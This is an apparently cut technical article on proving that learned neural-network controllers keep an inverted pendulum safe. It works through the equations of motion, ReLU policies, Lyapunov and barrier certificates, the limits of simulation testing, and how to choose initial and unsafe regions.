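# The inverted pendulum as a test case for verifying the safety of learned controllers, and its piecewise-linear version

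## The pendulum, the learned controller and what a safety proof claims

An inverted pendulum is a rod that pivots at its lower end and carries its weight above the pivot. It falls over unless a controller measures, many times a second, its lean and how fast the lean is changing, and uses those measurements to drive either a motor at the pivot or a moving base underneath. Researchers who want to prove that a neural network can safely run a physical machine commonly try their methods on this device first. They aim to show mathematically that, if the rod starts from any position in a stated set, it will never fall while the network controls it.

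The pendulum's physics has one nonlinear term, the sine of the lean angle, and one important family of solvers can handle only linear formulas. *Infinite Time Horizon Safety of Bayesian Neural Networks* (Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues, 2021) therefore uses a piecewise-linear version of the pendulum, which replaces the sine curve with a few straight segments. Both versions start from the same equation.

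### The equation of motion

The pendulum is a ball of mass m, in kilograms, at the end of a massless rod of length l, in metres. The angle θ is the rod's lean from upright, in radians, and its rate of change is the angular velocity ω, in radians per second. The pair (θ, ω) is the pendulum's state. A motor at the pivot applies a torque u, in newton-metres, which is positive when it acts to increase θ. The angular acceleration is θ'', and g is the acceleration due to gravity.

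Two torques act about the pivot. Gravity pulls the ball down with force mg, and the ball sits a horizontal distance l sin θ from the pivot, so gravity contributes mgl sin θ in the direction of the lean. The motor contributes u. Newton's second law for rotation equates their sum with the moment of inertia, ml², times the angular acceleration:

ml² θ'' = mgl sin θ + u

Dividing by ml² gives the form that the rest of the subject uses:

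θ'' = (g/l) sin θ + u/(ml²)

Poonawala's *The Simple Pendulum* adds a friction term, −bθ', to the right side of the same equation. JuliaReach's *Inverted Pendulum*, a worked benchmark from a software project for computing which states a system can reach, also includes a friction coefficient but sets it to zero. Tedrake's *Underactuated Robotics* (2024) measures the angle from the hanging position instead of from the top, which flips the sign of the gravity term, so anyone comparing two papers should first check where each measures the angle from.

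From here on, the example pendulum has m = 1 kg, l = 1 m, g = 9.81 m/s², no friction, and a motor that can supply at most 15 N·m in either direction. Its equation is θ'' = 9.81 sin θ + u. Gravity's torque peaks at 9.81 N·m, when the rod is horizontal, so the motor can overcome gravity at every angle. Tedrake explains that a motor with a maximum torque below mgl cannot drive the pendulum straight to the top from some states and has to swing it back and forth to build up energy first. A 15 N·m limit avoids this, but the motor can slow a rod falling through the horizontal by only 5.19 rad/s².

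Digital controllers act at intervals. Zhu, Magill and colleagues (2019), in *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the torque stays constant during each interval and approximate the motion with Euler's method, which multiplies the current rate of change by the length of the interval and adds the result to the current state. With an interval of 0.05 s, the worked pendulum moves from step k to step k+1 by

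θₖ₊₁ = θₖ + 0.05 ωₖ

ωₖ₊₁ = ωₖ + 0.05 (9.81 sin θₖ + uₖ)

If the rod starts at rest at 0.1 rad with the motor off, its velocity is 0.049 rad/s after one step, but its angle doesn't change until the second step.

### Why the uncontrolled rod falls

When the pendulum is upright and still (θ = 0 and ω = 0) and no torque is applied, its acceleration is zero, so this state is a rest point. Tedrake calls a rest point stable if, for every distance ε, however small, there is a distance δ such that any trajectory that starts within δ of the rest point stays within ε of it forever. Otherwise, the rest point is unstable.

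Upright fails it, and the rate of failure is easy to compute. For small angles sin θ is nearly equal to θ (at 0.1 rad the error is under 0.2 percent), so with the motor off the equation becomes θ'' = (g/l) θ. Its solutions have the form

θ(t) = A e^(λt) + B e^(−λt), with λ = √(g/l) = 3.13 per second

The starting state determines A and B. A is zero only if the rod is moving towards upright at exactly 3.13 times its angle per second. Otherwise the growing term comes to dominate, and the deviation then doubles every ln 2/3.13 = 0.22 s. Released at rest from 0.01 rad, roughly half a degree, the rod passes 0.1 rad in just under a second and 0.5 rad about half a second later. The mass does not affect these times, but a shorter rod falls faster.

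The Euler version behaves almost the same way. Each step multiplies the growing part by 1 + 0.05 × 3.13 = 1.157, which gives a doubling time of 0.24 s. This growth is slightly slower than in the continuous model, so a safety proof for the Euler version may not fully carry over to the continuous one.

All of this concerns the pendulum alone, which control engineers call the open loop. The pendulum and its controller together form the closed loop, which may still be unstable, as it is with some trained controllers described in a later section.

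### How a neural network comes to supply the torque

A policy is a function that takes the state and returns a torque, u = π(θ, ω). When the policy is a neural network, its weights come from training, usually in one of two ways. In reinforcement learning, the training program simulates the pendulum repeatedly, scores each moment with a reward (for example, high when the rod is near upright), and adjusts the weights to raise the expected total reward. In imitation learning, the program adjusts the weights until the network's torques match those of an existing controller. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) first trains a pendulum network for 1,000 passes to copy a linear-quadratic regulator, a classical controller whose torque is a fixed weighted sum of angle and velocity, and then trains the network further. In *Synthesis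 and SOS-based Stability Verification of a Neural-Network-Based Controller*, Detailleur, Wahby and colleagues (2025) trained a network for a real two-wheeled balancing robot to copy a model predictive controller, which needs more computation because it solves a small planning problem at every step.

Most of the networks in this literature use the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which leaves positive inputs unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Each layer multiplies its input x by a matrix of weights W, adds a vector b and applies the ReLU to every entry, giving ReLU(Wx + b). The last layer usually omits the ReLU so that the torque can be negative.

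A network with two ReLU units is already enough to balance the worked pendulum. Let z = −20θ − 6ω, a push against both the lean and its speed, and set

u = −15 + ReLU(z + 15) − ReLU(z − 15)

When z is between −15 and 15, the first unit is on and the second is off, so u = z. Below −15 both are off and u = −15. Above 15 both are on, the two z terms cancel, and u = 15. The network is therefore a linear rule with its output kept within the motor's limit, and it divides the plane of states into three regions, each with its own linear formula. It is also a plausible stand-in for a trained policy, since Zhu and colleagues approximated the trained network for their own pendulum with a linear rule, −12.05 times the angle minus 5.87 times the velocity.

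Every ReLU network has this structure, whatever its size. As long as the same units stay on and the same units stay off, each unit either passes its input through unchanged or returns zero. Both operations are linear, so the network's output is a linear formula with a constant term, and that formula changes only where a unit switches. Larger networks can have more pieces. JuliaReach's pendulum controller has two hidden layers of 25 units. The units in the first layer switch along at most 25 lines in the plane of states, which divide it into at most 326 pieces. The second layer can divide each of those into at most 326 again, so the network has at most 106,276 pieces. A real network will usually have far fewer, but still too many to check by hand. The closed loop is still not piecewise linear, because the pendulum's own equation contains a sine.

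### Good performance, stability and safety

People say that a controller "works" and can mean at least three things by it, which come apart even on a pendulum this simple.

The first is good average performance, which reinforcement learning optimises. Suppose the reward is one point for each step on which the rod is up, and each run lasts 200 steps. A policy that balances the rod in 999 runs out of 1,000, and drops it after 20 steps in the other, averages 199.82 points out of 200, so nobody reading the training curve would notice the failure. Adding a safety constraint to the training doesn't necessarily help, because the constraint usually limits an expected cost. Lechner and colleagues object that this makes violations unlikely "but nonetheless possible".

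Closed-loop stability is a claim about behaviour near the rest point. The two-unit policy has a strong form of it, called asymptotic stability, in which a small deviation from upright shrinks towards zero, here by about 15 percent per step on average. Detailleur and colleagues proved local asymptotic stability for their robot's network and estimated the region of states from which the robot returns to balance. But a stable controller can still crash. If the worked pendulum starts at 0.3 rad, moving outwards at 2 rad/s, the policy applies its full 15 N·m, and the rod leans out to 0.53 rad on the fourth step before it returns and settles upright. If there were a wall at 0.5 rad, the rod would hit it.

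Safety needs two sets of states before it means anything: an initial region X₀, from which the system may start, and an unsafe region Xᵤ, which it must never enter. Dawson, Gao and Fan (2022), in *Safe Control with Learned Certificates*, define a system as safe if

x(0) ∈ X₀ implies x(t) ∉ Xᵤ for all t ≥ 0

where x(t) is the state at time t. Nothing in the definition asks the rod to settle. A policy that kicked the rod away from dead centre and then let it rock between −0.1 and 0.1 rad forever would leave upright unstable, and would be perfectly safe with respect to a wall at 0.5 rad.

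### What simulated runs leave open

Simulating the closed loop many times and looking for falls is a good way to find failures. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) describes three tasks for such testing: finding a disturbance that breaks the safety property, finding the most likely failure, and estimating how often failures occur. There are two gaps between this kind of testing and a proof that no failures exist.

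One limitation of a simulation is that it covers only a finite time. Suppose a policy almost stabilizes the pendulum in the worked example, but a small deviation grows by 0.1% on each step. A deviation that starts at 0.001 rad reaches only 0.0012 rad after ten seconds, which looks like perfect balance on a plot. If growth continues at that rate, the rod passes 0.5 rad after a little over five minutes.

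The other is the number of starts, which is infinite. In JuliaReach's benchmark, the controller has to bring the angle down to between 0 and 1 rad by time 0.5 and keep it there until time 1 (the pendulum uses scaled units, so these are not seconds). The software proves that it does so for all starting angles from 1 to 1.175 rad and starting velocities from 0 to 0.2. If the range of angles is widened to 1.2 rad, the run from the far corner, 1.2 rad with velocity 0.2, violates the requirement. All the failing starts must then lie in the added strip, which is one eighth of the wider box. Even if every start in that strip failed, ten runs from random starts would miss all of them about a quarter of the time. If only a sliver near the corner fails, ten runs would almost certainly miss it. A tester who always tries the corners would have caught this failure, but could miss one that lies elsewhere.

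More runs tighten the estimate of the failure probability but do not bring it to zero. Lechner and colleagues point out that a 99.9 percent safety guarantee for an autonomous vehicle is not good enough once there are millions of vehicles. Similarly, Davydov (2025) notes in *Verifying Closed-Loop Contractivity of Learning-Based Controllers via Partitioning* that penalising instability at sampled states during training typically gives no guarantee about the states between them.

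Simulation can count as proof when it is combined with bounds on how the simulated state can spread over time. *Practical Bounds of Dynamic System Simulator for Stability Verification* (Kim, 2025) derives such bounds, so that a finite number of runs can cover a continuous range of states. It tests the method on an inverted pendulum with a controller that combines reinforcement learning and a linear-quadratic regulator. The runs alone would not provide the guarantee. The pendulum is a difficult case for such bounds because, with the motor off, two Euler runs that start close together can be about 18 times as far apart one second later.

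### Certificates

A certificate is a function or a set with properties that, if they hold at every relevant state, prove a claim about all trajectories. Checking them requires considering only one step of the closed loop, because induction extends the result to any number of steps. Below, x is a state and x⁺ is the state one step later under the policy.

A positive invariant is a set S of states that the closed loop never leaves:

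x ∈ S implies x⁺ ∈ S

If S also contains the whole initial region and no unsafe state, the system is safe forever, because it starts in S and each step keeps it there. Lechner and colleagues call such a set a safe positive invariant.

A barrier function describes an invariant of this kind by its sign. In the version that Zhu and colleagues use, it is a function E that is positive on every unsafe state, zero or negative on every initial state, and never rises from one step to the next:

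E(x⁺) ≤ E(x)

A trajectory that starts where E is zero or negative stays there, so it never reaches an unsafe state. Strictly, the inequality is needed only at those states, since no safe trajectory visits the others. Dawson and colleagues also put the invariant where the function is zero or negative, but *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) puts it where the function is zero or positive.

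A Lyapunov function proves convergence. It works like a generalised energy V, which is zero at the rest point, positive everywhere else and lower after every step:

V(x⁺) < V(x) for every x other than the rest point

Li and colleagues require these conditions on a positive invariant around the rest point, and strengthen the last one so that V falls by at least a fixed fraction at each step. Every trajectory that starts inside the invariant then converges to the rest point. Dawson and colleagues observe that a Lyapunov function also yields barrier functions. If V decreases throughout the set of states where V is at most some constant c, then that set is a positive invariant and V − c is a barrier function for it.

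The two-unit policy makes all of this concrete. Consider

V(θ, ω) = 10.19θ² + 6θω + ω²

If sin θ were exactly θ, every step on which the motor stays within its limit would multiply V by 0.725. The real sine changes this factor slightly. Within the set where V ≤ 0.2975, the angle never exceeds 0.5 rad and the torque never exceeds 3.5 N·m, and a short calculation shows that V still falls by at least 24 percent per step. The set, which is an ellipse, is therefore a positive invariant. Suppose the initial region is all states with an angle of at most 0.1 rad and a velocity of at most 0.2 rad/s, in either direction, and the unsafe region is every angle beyond 0.5 rad. The largest value of V on the initial region is 0.262, so that region lies inside the ellipse, and every unsafe state lies outside it. V − 0.2975 is therefore a barrier function, which proves without simulation that the stepped pendulum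 is safe for all time from each of the infinitely many initial states.

The check is short because the policy follows one linear formula throughout the ellipse. A trained network may switch formulas many times inside the same region. The function V must then be found by search, and it is often a second neural network.

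## Why the pendulum is a standard test, and which version to use

Researchers start with the pendulum partly because its state is just an angle and an angular velocity, so the ellipse that proves the two-unit policy safe can be drawn on a flat plot. Upright is also an unstable rest point, so a poor policy drops the rod. The pendulum's equation contains a sine, which some proof methods cannot handle directly, its motor has a limit, and many earlier papers used it. These reasons are sound up to a point, but the name "inverted pendulum" covers such different systems that readers often cannot compare two results published under it.

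### The reasons for using it

The pendulum has only two states, so a Lyapunov function for it is easier to plot than one for a larger system. *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions* (Long, Cortés and Atanasov, 2025) uses a relaxed Lyapunov function, which may rise for a few steps as long as a weighted average of its next values is below its current value. For a pendulum that has to swing itself up, the paper plots this function over the entire set of states. A cart-pole, a rod hinged to a moving cart, has four states: the cart's position and speed and the rod's angle and angular velocity. For this system, the paper shows three two-dimensional slices, each with the remaining states fixed at zero.

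They then checked the condition at 10,000 random states of the pendulum and 1,000,000 of the cart-pole, and it held at all of them. The cart-pole sample is larger but sparser, because a million points spread evenly over four dimensions give about 32 per axis, while 10,000 over two dimensions give 100. Even for the pendulum, a plot helps readers find mistakes but is not a proof, because there are gaps between its points.

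The pendulum's instability when upright exposes bad policies quickly. In *Neural Simplex Architecture*, Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) pair a neural network with a trusted backup controller. The backup takes over when the network proposes an "unrecoverable" action, one that would lead within a step to a state where the backup can no longer guarantee safety. They trained some pendulum policies by replacing each unrecoverable action with the backup's action and having the network learn from the replacement. They trained others by penalising the network for an unrecoverable action and ending the run. After a million training steps, they tested every policy from the same 1,000 random starts. The policies trained on replacements produced an unrecoverable action in every run, while the penalised policies never did. An unrecoverable action does not always end in a fall, however.

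Small faults near upright are easier to miss because some checks exclude that region. Long and colleagues observe that reinforcement learning policies often settle near upright instead of exactly at it, so they exclude a ball of radius 0.05 around upright from both training and checking. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* also excludes a small neighbourhood, because the decrease that the solver must confirm shrinks to zero there, and acknowledges that its result does not establish asymptotic stability. A policy that left the upright position unstable and rocked the rod by a fraction of a degree could pass either check.

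The sine is an obstacle for some methods. Sum-of-squares methods, for example, prove that a polynomial is never negative by writing it as a sum of squares of other polynomials, and a sine is not a polynomial. In *Learning Safe Neural Network Controllers with Barrier Certificates*, Zhao, Zeng and colleagues (2020) train a policy and a barrier function together, using a pendulum model that approximates sin θ with θ − θ³/6. Their solver did not require this approximation, since in the same paper it verified a controller for a car whose equation contains a sine. They took the pendulum model, including the cubic approximation, from Zhu and colleagues.

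There is also an exact way out. If s = sin θ and c = cos θ become states in place of θ, the motion obeys

s' = cω, c' = −sω, ω' = (g/l) s + u/(ml²), with s² + c² = 1

and every term is a polynomial as long as the torque is one too. The cost is an extra state variable, and a ReLU policy still needs separate treatment. The sine therefore makes the pendulum a fair test for linear and polynomial solvers, but it adds little difficulty for solvers that accept a sine as it stands.

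The torque limit matters because without one, a controller can apply −mgl sin θ to cancel gravity exactly and then add a weighted sum of angle and velocity. The result is a linear system, and proving its stability is a textbook exercise. Zhao and colleagues state no torque limit for their pendulum. With a limit, there are states from which no policy can stop the rod before it reaches a given angle, and a safety certificate must exclude those states from the region it certifies as safe.

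A new paper's results are comparable with earlier ones only when it uses the same set-up. Long and colleagues reused a second pendulum, a path-following vehicle, a planar quadrotor model and the network designs from 2024 work by Yang and colleagues, so comparing the two papers is meaningful. The tool competition on neural-network control, covered in a later section, has its own pendulum.

### The case against it

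Balancing a pendulum is an easy control problem. A fixed weighted sum of angle and velocity is enough to control it, and some of the networks in this literature begin by copying such a rule. Even the harder swing-up task no longer distinguishes between the main training algorithms. Long and colleagues certified swing-up policies trained with three of them, and all three policies passed at every sampled state. On the cart-pole, one of the three algorithms produced a policy that failed to stabilise the rod from some starting states.

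The usual defence of the pendulum is that it tests the proof method, not the policy. An easy control problem even helps, because good controllers for it exist. When a search for a certificate fails, the cause is therefore the trained policy or the search, not an impossible task.

The pendulum's low dimension is harder to defend. In *Data-Driven Yet Formal Policy Synthesis for Stochastic Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, Nazeri, Badings and colleagues (2025) divide the pendulum's states into a grid of 32 by 10 cells. Building their model from this grid takes about ten minutes on a 32-core computer. Two pendulums side by side would need 102,400 cells at the same resolution, instead of 320. Nazeri and colleagues say their method suits only systems with few state variables. Long and colleagues note that nobody has yet applied their method to humanoid robots or dexterous hands.

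There is also evidence that the pendulum's small size is not the only reason a method can look better on it than on other systems. Long and colleagues measured how much the region they could certify grew when the Lyapunov function had to fall only on average over three steps, rather than at every step. On the pendulum it grew from 42.87 to 89.59, a 109 percent increase. On the vehicle it grew from 21.81 to 23.93 and on the quadrotor from 103.26 to 113.53, about 10 percent each. The vehicle also has two states, so dimension cannot explain why the pendulum gained so much more than the vehicle. This is one paper with one set of training choices, but someone who saw only its pendulum result would expect far too much of the method elsewhere. Failure on the pendulum is a good reason to doubt a method, but success is only weak evidence that it will work on other systems.

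### The versions in use

Five versions of the pendulum are common enough to need distinguishing. One replaces the pendulum's equations with a neural network trained to reproduce them. Samanipour and Poonawala (2025), in *Replacing K∞ Function with Leaky ReLU in Barrier Function Design*, train a ReLU network with eight hidden units, then search for a barrier function for that network. In the table, b is a friction coefficient, M is the mass of the cart, x is its position and F is the force on it.

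| Version | Equation | Parameters in use |
|---|---|---|
| Full sine with friction | θ'' = (g/l) sin θ − bω/(ml²) + u/(ml²) | Long and colleagues, second pendulum: m = 0.15 kg, l = 0.5 m, g = 9.81 m/s², b = 0.1, limit 6 N·m, Euler steps of 0.05 s |
| Cubic Taylor polynomial | θ'' = (g/l)(θ − θ³/6) + u/(ml²) | Zhao and colleagues: m = 1, l = 1, g = 9.8, no friction, no stated limit |
| Linearised | θ'' = (g/l) θ + u/(ml²) | No standard set; for the worked pendulum, θ'' = 9.81θ + u |
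| Pendulum on a cart | lθ'' = g sin θ − x'' cos θ and (M + m)x'' + mlθ'' cos θ − mlω² sin θ = F | Set by the simulator; Long and colleagues use the cart-pole from the DeepMind Control Suite |
| Learned network dynamics | (θ', ω') = N(θ, ω), where N is a ReLU network that imitates θ' = ω, ω' = sin θ + u | Samanipour and Poonawala: no units, u = −3θ − 3ω, cut off at ±1.5 |

The cubic is accurate only near upright. At π/6 rad, the edge of the safe region that Zhao and colleagues chose, it is less than 0.07 percent below the sine, but at the horizontal it is 7.5 percent too low. It crosses zero at 2.45 rad, and from there to the hanging position, gravity in the model pulls the rod back towards upright. The linearised version is too high, by 4.7 percent at π/6 and 57 percent at the horizontal. Designers mainly use it to design a controller, which they then test on the full equation.

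The cart adds states, but the bigger change is in how the rod can be controlled. A motor at the pivot can hold a leaning rod still, but a cart must keep accelerating at g tan θ to do so, and it eventually runs out of track. When the rod is horizontal, cos θ is zero and the cart's acceleration has no effect on the angle.

When the dynamics are learned, the proof applies to the network. Its eight hidden units divide the state plane into at most 37 pieces, which makes the search easy. However, the barrier function does not guarantee safety under the original sine dynamics without a bound on the difference between the two, which the paper does not give.

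The full sine is the appropriate version for claims about a physical pendulum. The cubic is a reasonable substitute if every state in the proof stays within about half a radian of upright and the proof accounts for the approximation error. The pendulum on a cart is useful for testing whether a method still works in more dimensions. A later section covers the piecewise-linear version and the related pendulum between elastic walls.

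### The torque ratio

Among full-sine pendulums, one number explains much of the difference in difficulty. Measure time in units of √(l/g), so that the new time is t√(g/l). The frictionless equation becomes

θ'' = sin θ + u/(mgl)

Mass, length and gravity now appear only in the product mgl, the largest torque gravity can exert. If the controller acts continuously, the only constant left is the torque ratio, u_max/(mgl), where u_max is the torque limit. Two frictionless pendulums with the same ratio are the same system running at different speeds. Samanipour and Poonawala write their equation in this scaled form, so their torque limit of 1.5 is the ratio. The worked pendulum's ratio is 15/9.81 = 1.53, so the two systems are nearly the same, although their parameters look very different.

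To hold the rod still at an angle θ from upright, the motor must supply a torque of mgl sin θ. If the ratio of its maximum torque to mgl is above 1, it can hold the rod at any angle. If the ratio is below 1, it can hold the rod only near the upright and hanging positions, within the angle whose sine equals the ratio. Between those two zones, the rod falls even at full torque.

The ratio also fixes how fast a rod the motor can catch. Suppose the rod passes upright at speed ω₀ and the motor opposes it with full torque. By the time the rod reaches θ, the motor has removed energy u_max θ and gravity has added mgl(1 − cos θ), so the rod stops where

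½ml²ω₀² = u_max θ − mgl(1 − cos θ)

The last column of the next table gives the highest speed the rod can have when upright and still stop before reaching the horizontal, ignoring friction and time steps. The swing-up pendulum needs an adjustment because it comes from Gymnasium, a library of simulated control tasks, which models a uniform rod instead of a ball on a massless one. The weight acts halfway along the rod, so gravity's largest torque is mgl/2, and the moment of inertia is ml²/3. Long and colleagues write the torque limit as mgl/5, which is 0.4 times gravity's largest torque here, though it would be 0.2 times for a ball on a massless rod.

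| Pendulum | Largest gravity torque | Torque limit | Ratio | Highest speed it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long and colleagues, swing-up | 5 | 2 | 0.4 | 1.56 rad/s |
| Samanipour and Poonawala | 1 (scaled) | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.65 (scaled) |
| Worked pendulum | 9.81 | 15 | 1.53 | 5.24 rad/s |
| Nazeri and colleagues | 9.81 | 17.5 | 1.78 | 5.95 rad/s |
| Long and colleagues, second pendulum | 0.736 | 6 | 8.2 | 21.5 rad/s |

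All the published rows come from 2025, and their ratios differ by a factor of about 20, with both extremes coming from the same paper. Near the top, the swing-up pendulum's motor can hold the rod only within 0.41 rad (about 24 degrees) of upright, while its set of states includes speeds up to 8 rad/s. From most states, the policy has to let the rod fall and pump energy into the swing. Long and colleagues note that earlier work could usually verify stability for such a pendulum only in a small neighbourhood of upright. Their own evidence for it is weaker than for the second, easier pendulum, although both results count as certifying an inverted pendulum. The swing-up result rests on plots and sampled states, while the result for the second pendulum, whose motor is eight times stronger than gravity, was formally proved with a neural-network verifier.

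The ratio leaves out friction, the time step and noise. Friction makes the second pendulum easier still, because it cuts the growth rate of small deviations from 4.43 to 3.29 per second. With the motor off, a small deviation grows by about 16 percent per step on the worked pendulum and by 31 percent on the one that Nazeri and colleagues use, which has a time step of 0.1 s. They also add random noise of up to 0.1 rad to the angle at every step.

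The equation that Nazeri and colleagues print may contain a misprint that could matter more than any of this. It multiplies gravity's contribution to the velocity by the time step, but not the motor's. If the equation is correct as printed, full torque changes the velocity by 17.5 rad/s in a single step instead of 1.75, and the ratio of torque to gravity is 17.8. We can't tell from the equation alone which pendulum they tested.

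Even the size of a certified region depends on the units. The smallest region that Long and colleagues certify on the second pendulum has an area of 42.87, which is larger than the whole domain Samanipour and Poonawala consider (39.5). In scaled units, Long and colleagues' region has an area of only 9.7.

### What a report must state

For another group to repeat a pendulum test, the report has to give:

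- The full equation of motion, including where the angle is zero and whether it starts again after a full turn. On the second pendulum of Long and colleagues the angle runs from −12 to 12 rad, so a rod that has gone once round and stands upright still counts as 6.28 rad away.
- The mass, length, gravity, friction and torque limit, with the torque ratio worked out. The form of the friction term matters as well. Because Long and colleagues divide b by ml², their 0.1 slows the rod by 2.67 rad/s² for each rad/s of speed.
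- Whether the proof covers continuous time or steps, and for steps, their length, the integration rule and the exact update that the code performs.
- The distribution of any noise, and the state variables it affects.
- The policy's weights and inputs, and whether the policy or the simulator cuts off the torque at the limit.
- The initial region, the unsafe region, the domain of the check and any neighbourhood of upright that the check leaves out.
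- The property that the authors claim, and whether a solver proved it or samples support it. If they report the size of a region, they should give its units and its share of the domain. The largest region on the second pendulum of Long and colleagues, 89.59, covers about 16 percent of theirs.

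## Choosing the initial and unsafe regions

In the safety proof for the two-unit policy, the rod starts within 0.1 rad of upright, and angles beyond 0.5 rad are unsafe. Other choices could have made the proof trivial or impossible. If the initial region contained only the state where the rod is upright and still, a policy that never switched the motor on would be provably safe, because the rod in the model would stay balanced forever. If the initial region included a state where the rod is at 0.49 rad and moving outwards at 2 rad/s, no policy would be safe and any search for a certificate would fail, because a 15 N·m motor cannot stop the rod before 0.5 rad.

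### Regions in published tests

Published pendulum tests differ widely in their initial and unsafe regions, and in what they claim about them. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *A Symbolic Neural Network Representation*, checked whether a network could let a pendulum from Zhu and colleagues leave a small box within a fixed number of steps. Mazouz, Muvvala and colleagues (2022), in *Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Dynamic Systems via Stochastic Barrier Functions*, put a lower bound on the probability that a pendulum with random noise stays in its safe set. Kong, Escobar and colleagues (2026), in *Training with Hard Constraints*, trained a policy and a certificate together for a randomly disturbed pendulum that must swing itself up.

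| Test | Where the rod starts | What it must not enter | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019 | θ within ±0.35, ω within ±0.35 | θ beyond ±0.5 or ω beyond ±0.5 | Never enter, for a fixed number of steps |
| Lechner and colleagues, 2021 | θ within ±π/6 (0.524), ω within ±0.2 | θ at or beyond ±0.9, or ω at or beyond ±2 | Never enter, for all time |
| Mazouz and colleagues, 2022 | θ within ±π/36 (0.087) | θ beyond ±π/15 (0.209) or ω beyond ±1 | Never enter, for a fixed number of steps, with some probability |
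| JuliaReach | θ from 1 to 1.175, ω from 0 to 0.2 (scaled) | θ outside 0 to 1, between times 0.5 and 1 | Never enter during that window |
| Long and colleagues, 2025, swing-up | All states more than 0.05 from upright | Nothing | Converge to the neighbourhood of upright |
| Nazeri and colleagues, 2025 | One given state | An unsafe set | Reach a goal and avoid, with some probability |
| Kong and colleagues, 2026, swing-up | Near the hanging position | High speeds and full rotations | Reach near-upright and avoid, with probability at least 0.95 |

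The description of a region doesn't always match its numerical limits. Sotoudeh and Thakur describe their unsafe states as those in which the pendulum "dips below the horizontal" or moves too fast. But their angle limit is 0.5 rad, which is 29 degrees from upright, and the horizontal is at 90 degrees. A safety proof for these regions therefore establishes more than the description implies. A violation could be a rod that leans by 30 degrees and comes back without falling, or one that moves at 0.51 rad/s.

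Lechner and colleagues' unsafe region, which is meant to represent a fallen pendulum, starts at 0.9 rad (52 degrees). Checking whether that threshold is sensible requires their equation of motion, which appears to contain a misprint. As printed, it adds the acceleration due to gravity to the velocity at every step without multiplying by the time step of 0.05 s. A pendulum at π/6 rad would then gain 4.9 rad/s in one step, of which the motor could cancel only 0.47 rad/s, so it would immediately exceed the speed limit of 2 rad/s. No certificate could exist for an initial region that includes this angle, yet Lechner and colleagues report finding one, so their code almost certainly includes the missing factor.

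With the factor restored, the regions look reasonable. The motor can hold the rod against gravity at angles up to 1.0 rad, slightly beyond the limit of 0.9 rad. From π/6 rad, full torque can stop a rod moving outwards at up to about 1.4 rad/s, and the initial region only allows speeds up to 0.2 rad/s.

### Why the safe box is not an invariant

In the test of Sotoudeh and Thakur, the states that are not unsafe form a box that contains every initial state. This box is not a certificate, because the closed loop can leave it. On the worked pendulum, a rod at 0.49 rad that moves outwards at 0.3 rad/s is at 0.505 rad one step later, outside the box. No policy can prevent this, because the torque does not appear in Euler's formula for the next angle.

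In continuous time, the motor can act before the rod reaches the 0.5 rad limit. But for any outward speed, however low, there are angles so close to the limit that the motor cannot stop the rod before it crosses.

The same thing happens at a corner of any box, where the rod is at the largest allowed angle and still moving outwards. This rules out using the initial region itself as the positive invariant, a shortcut that Sotoudeh and Thakur mention. On the worked pendulum, the corner of their initial region, 0.35 rad at 0.35 rad/s, moves to 0.3675 rad under every policy, which is outside the region.

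A certified set must therefore exclude states near the limit where the rod is moving outwards, but it can include states at the same angle where the rod is moving inwards. This is why the ellipse from the two-unit proof is tilted. At 0.35 rad, the ellipse contains only states where the rod is moving back towards upright at between 0.66 and 1.44 rad/s.

### Which starts a controller can save

How much of the safe box a certificate could possibly cover depends on the motor, not on the policy. Suppose the rod is at angle θ and moves outwards at speed ω, and the unsafe region starts at angle d. The best that any controller can do is to push back with the full torque u_max. The energy balance used earlier for a rod passing upright then works from any starting angle. With every energy divided by ml², the rod starts with ω²/2, and on the way to the limit the motor removes u_max(d − θ)/(ml²) and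 gravity adds (g/l)(cos θ − cos d). The rod stops in time only if the motor can remove at least as much as the rod has plus what gravity adds:

ω²/2 ≤ u_max(d − θ)/(ml²) − (g/l)(cos θ − cos d)

A state that satisfies this is savable, meaning some controller can keep the rod safe forever starting from it. Once the rod has stopped, the motor can hold it there. The formula also works for negative θ, where the rod passes through upright on its way to the limit, and the formula's mirror image covers the limit on the other side.

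The formula is valid when u_max is at least mgl sin d, the torque needed to hold the rod at the limit. If the motor is weaker, gravity's torque exceeds u_max beyond the angle arcsin(u_max/(mgl)). The rod must stop before that angle, which replaces d in the formula.

The table below gives the fastest outward speeds, in rad/s, from which a controller can still keep the pendulum within a limit of 0.5 rad. The middle column comes from simulating the pendulum in the worked example with full torque.

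| Angle | 15 N·m, continuous time | 15 N·m, Euler steps of 0.05 s | 6 N·m, continuous time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.55 | 3.32 | 1.90 |
| 0.2 | 2.64 | 2.41 | 1.26 |
| 0.35 | 1.81 | 1.57 | 0.77 |
| 0.45 | 1.03 | 0.77 | 0.39 |

With a motor that has 60 percent less torque, the highest speed at which the pendulum can be saved from 0.35 rad is 58 percent lower. Either motor can still save it from the corner of Sotoudeh and Thakur's initial region, at 0.35 rad and 0.35 rad/s.

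At each angle, the time step lowers the highest velocity from which the motor can stop the rod in time by about a quarter of a radian per second. Euler's method moves the rod with the velocity it had before the motor acted, so braking takes effect one step late. This is why the rod in an earlier example, which started at 0.3 rad and 2 rad/s, leaned out to 0.53 rad under the two-unit policy. Full torque would have stopped it at 0.48 rad in continuous time, but with steps of 0.05 s even full torque lets it reach 0.53 rad. The extra lean therefore came from the starting state and the time step, not the policy. A check of an initial region by this method should use the same model as the proof.

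A given certificate may cover only some of the savable starts. A 15 N·m motor can easily hold a rod at rest at 0.35 rad, but the ellipse for the two-unit policy covers resting rods only up to 0.17 rad. The ellipse covers about an eighth of the area that the formula allows in continuous time. The two-unit policy may well handle some of the remaining states, but this certificate cannot prove them safe. The formula is still useful before a search begins because it identifies the starts for which no policy or certificate could work.

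### Choices that spoil the test

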